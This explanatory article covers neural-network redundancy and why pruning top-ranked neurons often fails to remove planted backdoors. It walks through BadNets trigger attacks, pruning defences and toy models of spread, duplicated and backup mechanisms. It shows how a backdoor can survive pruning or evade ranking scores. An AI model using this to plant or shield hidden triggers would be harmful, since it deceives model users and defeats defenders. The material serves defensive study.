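# Redundancy in deep networks and the limits of removing a learned behaviour by pruning its top-ranked neurons

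## Neurons, pruning and backdoors

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers often delete part of a trained network, which they call pruning. They first did this to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Security researchers later used pruning to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a network. They try to find the small group of components that carry the behaviour and delete only those.

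Pruning the top-ranked neurons removes a learned behaviour from some networks but not others. A network often behaves the same after losing many of its components, and a backdoor can be just as hard to remove. This is due to redundancy, which means that some of the network's components, or any of several different sets of them, can produce the same behaviour.

### Neurons, channels and attention heads

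A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced and turns it into a new list. A neuron, or unit, is one element of a layer, and the number it outputs is its activation. To get that number, the network multiplies each input to the neuron by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias and passes the total through a simple non-linear function φ:

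activation = φ(w · x + b)

x is the list of inputs, w is the neuron's weights and b is its bias. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which outputs zero when the total is negative and otherwise returns it unchanged, so the same neuron can output zero for some inputs and a positive number for others. In *Fine-Pruning*, which introduced the first pruning defence against backdoors, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) call a neuron dormant when its output is zero.

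Most of the image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes how strongly each location matches it. The resulting map of numbers is called a channel or feature map. Strictly speaking, each point on the map is a neuron, and all the neurons in a channel share one filter. Pruning papers usually count the whole channel as one neuron because pruning removes whole channels. By that count, ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, has only 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, according to Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*.

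Language models have a different design, the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Layers of ordinary neurons alternate with the attention layers, and each typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Because the heads' outputs are added, removing one head takes one term out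 of a sum, and the later layers still receive all the others.

### Ablation and pruning

Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs or its value on another input, then looks at what changes. The component can be restored afterwards. Pruning permanently removes weights, neurons, heads or layers from a trained network.

Pruning can be unstructured or structured, and Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) test both in *One Shot vs. Iterative*. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes a whole neuron, channel or layer with all its weights, and *SPRUNN* (2026) notes that removing a filter also removes the matching input to the next layer. Unstructured pruning is more precise and can usually cut more weights for the same loss of accuracy. Structured pruning removes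 some useful connections along with the useless ones, but it leaves a smaller, regular network that ordinary hardware can run faster. Removing whole neurons to eliminate a backdoor can also harm the ordinary task, because one neuron may serve both, as most neurons did in the network-security classifiers of *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019).

Pruning schedules also differ. One-shot pruning ranks the components once and removes the whole quota at once, while iterative pruning removes a few, ranks the rest again and repeats. Most recipes of either kind include fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a small dataset, to recover lost accuracy. If a behaviour disappears from a network that was both pruned and fine-tuned, pruning may not be the cause.

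### Backdoors, and the two numbers that measure them

A backdoor is a behaviour, planted in training or by editing weights, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a classifier for American traffic signs with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office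 and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who buys or downloads such a network will normally test it on ordinary images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the test does not reveal the backdoor.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, which is 90.3% in the yellow-square case. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A defence has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy. Lowering the attack success rate alone is trivial, because deleting every neuron would do it, but the network would then be useless.

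Wu and Wang planted a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each defence they tested 500 clean images.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 93.73% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.70% | 90.48% |
| Fine-tuning at twice the learning rate | 2.95% | 87.23% |
| Wu and Wang's pruning method | 0.45% | 90.20% |

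Doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) removed most of the remaining backdoor and lowered ordinary accuracy by another three points. The pruning method removed more of the backdoor than this harsher fine-tuning and preserved more ordinary accuracy, though accuracy still fell by three and a half points.

A real defender usually has some clean data but, unlike a researcher, does not have the trigger. The defender can therefore measure how much pruning lowers clean accuracy, but cannot measure the attack success rate.

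### Ranking neurons by importance

Deleting the top neurons requires an importance ranking, which orders neurons by a score meant to reflect how much each contributes to a behaviour. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) set out the main ways to compute this score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*.

The most direct way to score a neuron is to ablate it, by setting its activation h to zero, and measure how much the network's loss C changes. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and the score is |C(h = 0) − C(h)|. Molchanov and colleagues call this the oracle. It is slow to compute because each neuron needs a separate pass over the data, and VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 4,224 neurons in its convolutional layers.

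So people use cheaper stand-ins. One is weight size, for instance the average squared weight in a filter. Another is activation size, on the theory that a quiet feature detector can't be doing much. A gradient-based score does some calculus instead. The gradient ∂C/∂h is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes, and for a small enough change

C(h = 0) ≈ C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h

which makes the effect of ablation roughly |h · ∂C/∂h|, activation times gradient. The network's ordinary training computations already yield both quantities for every neuron at once. A loud neuron gets a low score if the loss barely depends on it.

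How well do the stand-ins work? Molchanov and colleagues compared each with the oracle by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are their averages within layers:

| Network and dataset | Weight size | Mean activation | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet (general photographs) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
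| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

In AlexNet trained on general photographs, activation size is almost useless for ranking neurons, while weight size works fairly well. The order reverses when the same architecture is fine-tuned to classify flowers. The gradient-based score is the best in every row, though only by a small margin in the first.

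Later work also suggests that weight size is a weak guide to importance. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) report a rank correlation with ablation of 0.965 for their best gradient-based score and 0.587 for weight size on ResNet-101, a much deeper network. On a small network, pruning the neurons with the smallest weights did as badly as pruning at random. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied single weights, which they also call neurons. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose individual removal hurt accuracy most, compared with 10% expected by chance. They warn that zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the ablation ranking is itself unreliable there.

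The result of a deletion experiment can depend heavily on how the neurons are ranked. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ranked the 5,484 filters of an image classifier separately for each of 100 photographs. One of their rankings, called conductance, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and credits each filter with the part of the final score that flows through it. Deleting filters in that order changed the predicted label after 3.7 deletions on average. With another gradient-based ranking, deleting the top ten filters changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images. Someone who had run only the second test could have concluded that the classifier was highly redundant.

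Even a perfect ranking becomes outdated as neurons are deleted, because the oracle scores each neuron with all the others still in place. Molchanov and colleagues found in 2019 that a ranking computed only once did clearly worse than one recomputed after each round of deletion.

The score also has to measure the behaviour being removed. All the losses above measure the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues rank neurons by average activation on clean inputs and delete the least active, in effect removing those the ordinary task needs least in the hope that they carry the backdoor. A researcher who has the trigger can target the backdoor more precisely, for example by using the trigger-activated change, which is the difference in a neuron's activation between an input with the trigger and the same input without it.

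### The claim, and three kinds of deletion

The claim to test is that deleting the top few per cent of a network's neurons, by an importance ranking of this sort, often leaves the behaviour in place. The claim depends heavily on how often this happens, and much of the evidence people cite on it is about a different question.

A network usually survives losing its least important neurons, which is why pruning works as compression. The survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) attributes this to heavy duplication among neurons. But surviving that loss shows only that the network had neurons to spare, not whether others could replace its important ones. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), deleting the 50 lowest-ranked neurons of a layer had a negligible effect on classification.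 In the same paper, removing a certain set of 70 neurons left the network unable to classify at all, while keeping those 70 and removing all the others did almost no harm. The network had a lot of spare capacity, but its other neurons could not replace those 70.

Surviving the deletion of a random set of neurons is also weak evidence that a behaviour is robust. Suppose a behaviour depends entirely on 5 neurons out of 1,000. Deleting 3% of the neurons at random will miss all five about 86% of the time, so the behaviour will usually look robust even though it is very fragile. Random deletion is still a useful control, because if deleting the top-ranked neurons does no more damage than deleting the same number at random, the ranking has probably not identified the neurons that matter.

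Only the loss of the most important neurons bears directly on the claim, and its effect can differ greatly from that of the other two kinds of loss, even within one network. Chen and colleagues added the same small constant to a tenth of the weights of a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by 45 points when they chose the largest weights, by 6 when they chose at random and by about 1 when they chose the smallest. They also deleted each tenth in turn and retrained what remained. The network recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights, which left it at chance level. The result does not carry over directly to whole neurons, because these are single weights and removing the largest takes away much of the network's capacity as well as their specific functions. It does show that a network's tolerance for losing its smallest weights predicts little about its tolerance for losing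 its largest.

If a behaviour survives the deletion of its top-ranked neurons, other parts of the network may also carry it, or the ranking may have picked the wrong neurons, as in the 5-in-100 result above. The number of inputs the behaviour covers also matters. Deleting the 3.7 filters reported by Dhamdhere and colleagues changed the label of one photograph, with the filters ranked afresh for each photograph, whereas a backdoor has to work on nearly every input that carries the trigger. In a network that judges whether a review is positive or negative, they found that a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction, and they described the network's behaviour as redundant.

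## Three ways a behaviour can survive the loss of its top-ranked neurons

A behaviour can survive the removal of its top-ranked neurons because many other neurons each contribute a little to it, because some neurons duplicate others, or because some start to matter only after others are removed. Small invented networks show how each case works with a few lines of arithmetic. The cases respond differently to further deletion, so a researcher might be able to tell them apart in a real network.

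### Many small contributions

A classifier gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. Suppose that on some photograph of a stop sign, "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4 points. The trigger adds 10 points to "speed limit", so the label flips with 6 points to spare. Those 10 points arrive through 200 neurons. The ten strongest give 0.2 each, which makes 2, and the other 190 share the remaining 8, at about 0.042 each. (All these figures are made up.)

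A defender with a perfect ranking deletes the top ten neurons, or 5%. The trigger still adds 8 points, twice the amount needed, so the network still outputs "speed limit". If the defender keeps deleting neurons in ranked order, the two labels tie after 105 deletions in total, and the 106th restores the correct answer.

If only the shares change, so that the top ten neurons give 0.8 points each and the other 190 share 2, the backdoor fails at the eighth deletion, when 3.6 points remain against a lead of 4. Deleting all ten leaves 2 points.

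The two networks have indistinguishable outputs, because the trigger flips the same sign by the same margin in both. The average neuron contributes 0.05 points in both, so removing 6 points at random takes about 120 deletions in either network. A perfect ranking reduces that to 8 in the concentrated network but only to 105 in the spread one.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the general rule for components that add into one score, which the network then compares with a threshold. On input x, component i adds βᵢαᵢ(x), where αᵢ(x) is its activity and βᵢ is a fixed weight. If the score clears the threshold by a margin g, deleting a set S of components flips the decision exactly when

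Σ βᵢαᵢ(x) > g, summed over the components in S

For the stop sign, g is 6. The top ten neurons account for 2 points in the spread network and 8 in the concentrated one.

Under this rule, a backdoor's survival depends on how much of the score the deleted neurons contributed and how far the score exceeded what the backdoor needed, not on the percentage of neurons deleted. Even a concentrated backdoor can survive if it is strong enough. If the trigger added 30 points and the top ten neurons contributed 80% of them, deleting those ten would leave 6 points, which is still enough to overcome a lead of 4.

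The same addition can make a powerful component look unimportant. Khemais constructs a pair of inputs, A and B, on which the network should decide differently. Each of several components adds 1 to the score on A and −0.5 to the score on B, and a constant brings the total on B to −1. Deleting one component moves B's score to −0.5, which doesn't change the decision. But copying one component's value from A into the run on B raises the score by 1.5, to +0.5, and flips the decision. This is true of every component, and the network contains no backups. In a small trained transformer, Khemais found a similar gap between copying and removal at one layer of neurons. Copying in that layer's output from the other input flipped 85% of the answers, while editing the relevant directions out of its weights left 57% of answers correct.

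The rule is exact only if deleting one component doesn't change the others' contributions. In a transformer, it often does change them, because later components compute from a residual stream that the deletion has altered. Khemais tested 39 combinations of deletions in five small transformers and found that the more the other contributions changed, the less often simple addition predicted the edited network's answers (rank correlation −0.83).

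A behaviour can also be spread across neurons that each produce it on different inputs. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) describes data made of N + 1 binary digits, where the first digit is the label. It always equals the parity of the rest (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones). One neuron can read the first digit directly, or 2ᴺ neurons (1,024 when N = 10) can each detect one pattern in the other digits. Both designs give identical labels on all the data, but deleting the single neuron removes the behaviour entirely, while deleting 5% of the detectors removes it on only about 5% of the patterns.

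### Copies

Casper and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A set of units is prunable if the network computes nearly the same function without it. A unit is redundant, in their narrower sense, if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. The simplest case is an exact copy. This definition of redundancy doesn't depend on how the unit affects the network's output.

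To show that neither implies the other, they start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities u and output weights θ, so its output is θᵀu. They then build networks twice as wide that compute exactly the same function.

- Activities [u, u] with output weights [θ, 0]. Half of the units are copies, and the network can lose the copies because they have zero weight.
- Activities [u, v] with output weights [θ, 0], where v is uncorrelated with u. The network can lose half of its units, although they copy nothing.
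- Activities [u, u] with output weights ½[θ + b, θ − b], where b is a large constant. Every unit has an exact copy, and the network can't afford to lose any of them.

The last design works because b cancels when both copies are present. If the network loses the copy with weight ½(θₖ − b), its output shifts by ½(b − θₖ)uₖ, which grows with b.

Suppose the trigger sets a single neuron's activity to 2 and the neuron's output weight is 5, so it contributes all 10 points to "speed limit". Suppose we then add an exact copy of the neuron and divide the weight of 5 between the two in different ways. "Speed limit" must still overcome a lead of 4 points.

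| Output weights | Points from each copy | Left after deleting the first | Left after deleting the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 and −5 (b = 15) | 20 and −10 | −10 | 20 |

The backdoor survives the loss of either copy only with the even split. With weights of 5 and 0, deleting the first copy ends the backdoor even though the second has identical activity, because the second's weight of 0 gives it no effect on later layers. With weights of 10 and −5, deleting the first copy also ends the backdoor, while deleting the second doubles the backdoor's strength.

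So finding many neurons with the same activity doesn't show that a behaviour will survive deletion, because the output weights matter just as much. Casper and colleagues give a safe way to remove a redundant unit by recomputing the weights of the remaining units, which plain pruning doesn't do. Here that means deleting the second copy and changing the first one's weight from 10 to 5.

The last row of the table also has a rough counterpart in real networks, where deleting more doesn't always push the output further in the same direction. Khemais trained transformers to look up the value of a key, with a marker that indicates whether to read the key literally or decode it first. Deleting one attention head from one of these networks made it decode 93% of the keys it should have read literally. When Khemais also deleted the layer of neurons after that head, the error reversed, and the network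 read literally 97.7% of the keys it should have decoded.

Casper and colleagues also found that as a network gets wider, the number of prunable units, redundant units or both usually grows faster than the network's size. They point out that units that can each be pruned alone can't necessarily be pruned together, and backups are the extreme case of this.

### Backups

Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, max(a, b), and the trigger sets both to 10. Deleting either number sets it to 0 but leaves the output at 10, because the other number is still 10. Deleting both reduces the output to 0.

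Ablating one neuron at a time shows no effect for a or for b, so the only two neurons that carry the backdoor rank at the bottom, among the neurons that do nothing. Measuring more finely won't help, because deleting either one alone doesn't change the score at all, whereas in the spread network each deletion changed the score a little even when the label stayed the same.

Ordinary neurons can produce this without any special repair machinery, since

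max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

When a is at least as large as b, the ReLU outputs zero, so b adds nothing. Setting a to zero makes the ReLU output b.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

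The preemption case corresponds to a = 10 and b = 8. Deleting a removes 2 points and deleting b removes none, so a ranks high and b ranks last. The defender deletes a, but the remaining 8 points still flip the label. The defender can then run the test again and find b. Exact ties give no such lead, and Mueller suggests that finding them may require searching over sets of components. The computation needed grows quickly, since the 4,810 neurons of a ResNet-18 form about 11.6 million pairs and far more triples.

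Could a cleverer score pick out a backup in the intact network? Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score can do so in general if it uses only a neuron's own activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. In their counterexample the output is

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after its removal. The backup neuron has activation b = 1. A second neuron, n, also has activation 1 but has no connection to the output.

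When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. The gradient is 1 − q = 0 for b and 0 for n. Activation size, activation times gradient and even the ablation oracle therefore give the two neurons the same score. Once the primary component is removed, the output equals b, so ablating b changes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

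Gong and colleagues rank components by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the primary set is removed. This method recovered most of the known backup heads in the language model GPT-2 small, but it requires identifying the primary set first.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort these arrangements into three kinds of gate, or rule for combining several inputs into one output. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Their toy transformer has two attention heads with constant outputs that sum to x. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER version, where one outputs 1.5.

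| Gate | Output | Both heads present | One deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The formula for the OR gate is a sum capped at 1. Mueller describes a neuron whose output levels off in the same way. Either of two inputs brings the output close to its maximum, and adding the other then raises it very little.

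AND is the easy case for a defender because deleting any one input breaks the behaviour. The spread backdoor is an ADDER gate followed by a comparison with the correct label's score, which makes it harder to classify. When "stop" leads by 4 points, either of the two 5-point copies is enough, so the pair acts as an OR gate. When it leads by 7, the attack needs both copies, so the pair acts as an AND gate. A researcher who records only the label will see two different mechanisms, and would have to record the score to see that the copies' points are added in both cases.

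A true OR gate needs a different test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising ablates a component by replacing its activation with one from an altered input, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising runs the altered input and restores one component's normal activation, to see what brings the behaviour back. As *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains, noising starts with every input to a gate switched on, so switching one off affects an AND or ADDER gate but not an OR gate, which its other inputs keep on. Denoising starts with every input off, so restoring any one of them can switch an OR gate on.

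For the max(a, b) backdoor, denoising means feeding in a clean stop sign and setting only a to its triggered value of 10. The label flips, which reveals a's role in the backdoor, and the same test on b reveals b's. Denoising works poorly on the spread backdoor, where one neuron adds at most 0.2 points, and only someone who has the trigger can run it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues ran both noising and denoising tests on the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output, which was partly to be expected because connections were labelled OR only if noising missed them. The labels also depend on how many connections each test keeps, and keeping more from one test than the other can cause ADDER connections to be mislabelled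 as AND or OR. The gates' inputs in the indirect-object task, where the model must work out which person receives something, are more persuasive evidence. OR gates took almost all their inputs from components that do the same job, while AND gates mostly combined inputs from components that do different jobs.

Perfect OR gates may still be uncommon. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions will often add up. Heimersheim and Nanda note that known backups compensate for only part of the loss, around 0.7 of it in one study, so ablating the original component still has a measurable effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. A real backdoor may well be a sum of contributions with some partial backup.

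### What each arrangement does to the attack-success curve

The attack success rate is measured across many images, and the correct label's lead varies from image to image. If the leads are spread evenly from 2 to 6 points, deleting neurons in order of importance gives these attack success rates for the two stop-sign networks.

| Neurons deleted, out of 200 | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
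| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 105 | 0% | 50% |
| 153 | 0% | 0% |

The concentrated backdoor drops sharply between the fifth and tenth deletions, while the spread one stays at 100% past the fiftieth and then declines gradually. A defender would probably have to stop long before the end of that decline, because deleting half of a layer is likely to damage ordinary accuracy too.

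Copies with equal weights stretch the curve because they get equal scores, so the defender deletes them one after another. If each of the ten strong neurons in the concentrated network became two neurons giving 0.4 points each, the backdoor on the original sign would fail at the sixteenth deletion instead of the eighth. Two copies therefore help an attacker very little against a defender who can delete a few per cent of a large network, though a hundred copies would turn a concentrated backdoor into a spread one. The curve can go up when copies have opposing weights. In the 20 and −10 case, deleting the negative copy lets the trigger flip signs with leads of up to 20 points, up from 10.

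With a backup, the curve depends on whether the researcher ranks the neurons again after each deletion. If a = 10 and b = 8, a one-shot ranking puts b last, so the attack survives until almost all the other neurons are deleted. If the researcher ranks again after deleting a, b moves to the top and the attack fails at the second deletion. Ranking again doesn't change the curve for the spread backdoor, because each neuron's contribution stays the same whichever others are missing. A plateau that collapses under repeated ranking therefore suggests a backup, while one that persists suggests a spread behaviour or a tie.

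Both schedules fail on exact ties, because a and b score zero as long as both are present. Deleting from the bottom of the ranking works better here. Once a is removed because it seems useless, b carries the whole behaviour and its score rises sharply. Chen, Yang and colleagues saw the same thing in their toy OR gate, where a search that removed unimportant connections one by one always kept one of the two, and which one depended on the search order. A researcher who has the trigger could first remove whatever the backdoor doesn't seem to need, and then delete the top-ranked neurons that remain.

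## What compression studies show about spare capacity

Trained networks have much spare capacity, and most of the evidence for this comes from engineers who wanted to make them smaller. They usually delete the weights, neurons or layers that seem least useful, or a random selection, and often retrain the network afterwards. A network that performs well after this may still depend on its top-ranked neurons.

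### Pruning followed by retraining

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained image classifiers, pruned every weight below a size threshold and retrained the weights that remained. By repeating the pruning and retraining, they cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

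Much of the ninefold reduction in AlexNet's weights depended on retraining. Without it, the network could lose only about half of its weights before accuracy fell. Retraining the pruned network took 173 hours, more than twice the 75 hours of the original training. The twofold reduction is therefore a better guide to how many weights the original trained network could lose, since the ninefold reduction shows how few weights can do the task after a lot of extra training.

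The spare weights were also spread very unevenly across the layers. VGG-16's largest layer kept 4% of its 103 million weights, while its first layer kept 58% of about 2,000. AlexNet's first layer kept 84%, although the whole network lost almost nine-tenths of its weights.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) removed the smallest weights from a trained network, reset the rest to the random values they had before training, and trained this smaller network again. They called it a winning ticket if it matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. On two small image datasets, they found winning tickets with less than 10–20% of the original weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and accuracy didn't drop below the original until about 3% of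 the weights remained. When the same pruned networks started from new random values, they learned more slowly and began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights left.

A winning ticket is a newly trained network. It keeps some of the old network's connections and their starting values but none of its trained weights, so its accuracy doesn't show how the old network would have behaved after the same deletions.

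### Removing weights from language models

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so recent studies often test it straight after pruning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, did this with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Their main pruning method, SparseGPT, isn't pure deletion, because it compensates for the missing weights by adjusting others in the same layer. These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of maths problems and one of programming problems:

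| Model | Weights removed | MATH-500 (harder levels) | AIME-25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion parameters | 0% | 80.2 | 32.5 | 43.2 |
| | 10% | 79.6 | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| | 50% | 56.9 | 20.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 0% | 82.4 | 34.2 | 58.7 |
| | 50% | 65.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 |
| | 60% | 30.0 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 0% | 88.4 | 54.2 | 73.2 |
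| | 50% | 82.4 | 35.8 | 62.4 |
| | 60% | 67.6 | 26.7 | 37.6 |

Removing a tenth of the smallest model's weights had almost no effect on its performance. Removing half of the largest model's weights lowered its score by 6 points on MATH-500 and by 18 points on the harder AIME-25 problems, so how much a model can spare depends on the task.

Some of the accuracy lost to pruning came from models failing to stop. Nguyen and colleagues took MATH-500 problems that an unpruned 7-billion-parameter model had solved and gave them to pruned versions of it. Increasing pruning from 50% to 60% raised the share of attempts that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% pruning, about 41% of the unfinished attempts on the benchmark already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then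 kept generating text, often in loops, until it reached the length limit.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed part of this without changing the weights, by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream that pushed the model towards finishing. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points. The damage was more severe at 70% pruning. Even when they fed the 7-billion-parameter model a correct solution up to the point where the original had stopped, it gave the stop marker a probability of only about 4%, down from over 90% at 60% pruning.

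When a model is pruned to remove a behaviour, the behaviour may disappear from the output because pruning has disrupted something else it depends on, such as the ability to finish an answer. A small change might then bring the behaviour back.

### Removing whole layers

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), removing one or two layers, at most 7% of a model's parameters, harmed reasoning more than removing 10% or 20% of its individual weights.

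Layer pruning usually deletes the layers that least change the direction of the residual stream. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) instead ranks layers by how far task accuracy falls without them. With this ranking, LLaMA-3-8B kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, after losing 22% of its layers. The usual method lowered accuracy more. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports that the layers that look redundant also change with the calibration setup, meaning the choices behind the scoring, such as which measure of performance to preserve. It concludes that redundancy isn't a fixed property of the network.

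HellaSwag only requires a model to choose between given answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the originals. Llama-3.1-8B recovered to about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only to 63.4% on tasks where it had to write a solution or a summary.

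Even fine-tuning on a single task restored only part of the accuracy lost to pruning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, pruning cut the Llama model's accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%. Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned all of its remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, which raised accuracy to 51.5% at best. A Qwen model fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. One pruned model set up a problem about eggs correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. On simple arithmetic with single-digit answers, average accuracy across the models fell from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 51.1%.

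Removing a single layer could also sharply reduce maths or coding performance, though for a few layers the effect was small, and summarising was mostly unaffected. The layers whose removal caused these drops varied between models. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that removing middle and deep layers sharply reduced GSM8K scores.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a damaged model can do, because guessing earns points. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models. The models kept at most 5% of their original score on function calling (calling a software tool with the right arguments) and at most 7% in maths. They seemed to do much better on knowledge and on safety (refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless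 ones), keeping 57% to 87% of their original scores.

Llama-3.2-1B kept 76% of its knowledge score, for example. But that score was only 32% to begin with, on questions with four options, so it had fallen to about 24%, no better than guessing. Dhoka and colleagues correct for this with

corrected retention = (score after − chance score) / (score before − chance score)

The corrected figure for Llama's knowledge is −0.05. For safety, it falls from 0.75 to 0.39.

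### Removing neurons from language models

Neuron pruning is the compression method closest to the deletions a backdoor defender would make. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, pruned neurons from two Llama-3.2 models, starting with those whose incoming weights covered the narrowest range. Pruning more neurons made the models worse at knowledge and maths but better at following instructions. Removing 40% of the smaller model's neurons raised its score on an instruction-following test from 10.4% to 15.2%.

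That result depended on the ranking. Martra also tried three other weight-based scores, and removing the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons under any of them severely damaged the smaller model. On one text-prediction test, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by thousands of per cent, compared with 230% for the ranking he adopted. Pruning can damage a network that has plenty of spare neurons if the ranking puts essential ones at the bottom.

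Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, found the opposite pattern for instruction following, which collapsed first, well before knowledge or reasoning. They attribute much of the loss on other tasks to a general failure to respond coherently. The difference may partly be because Martra used models without instruction tuning, which had little of this ability to lose. In the four instruction-tuned models that Dhoka and colleagues tested, however, instruction following was on average the least damaged of six abilities after the correction for chance. Abilities don't seem to fail in a fixed order, though maths is badly damaged in most of these studies.

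Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, ranked neurons by their relevance to one task. They took Qwen models specialised in maths or code and compared each neuron's average activation on that task with its average on unrelated question answering and conversation:

selectivity = (average on task − average on other text) / standard deviation

They then deleted the lowest-ranked neurons from every layer and measured accuracy before any fine-tuning.

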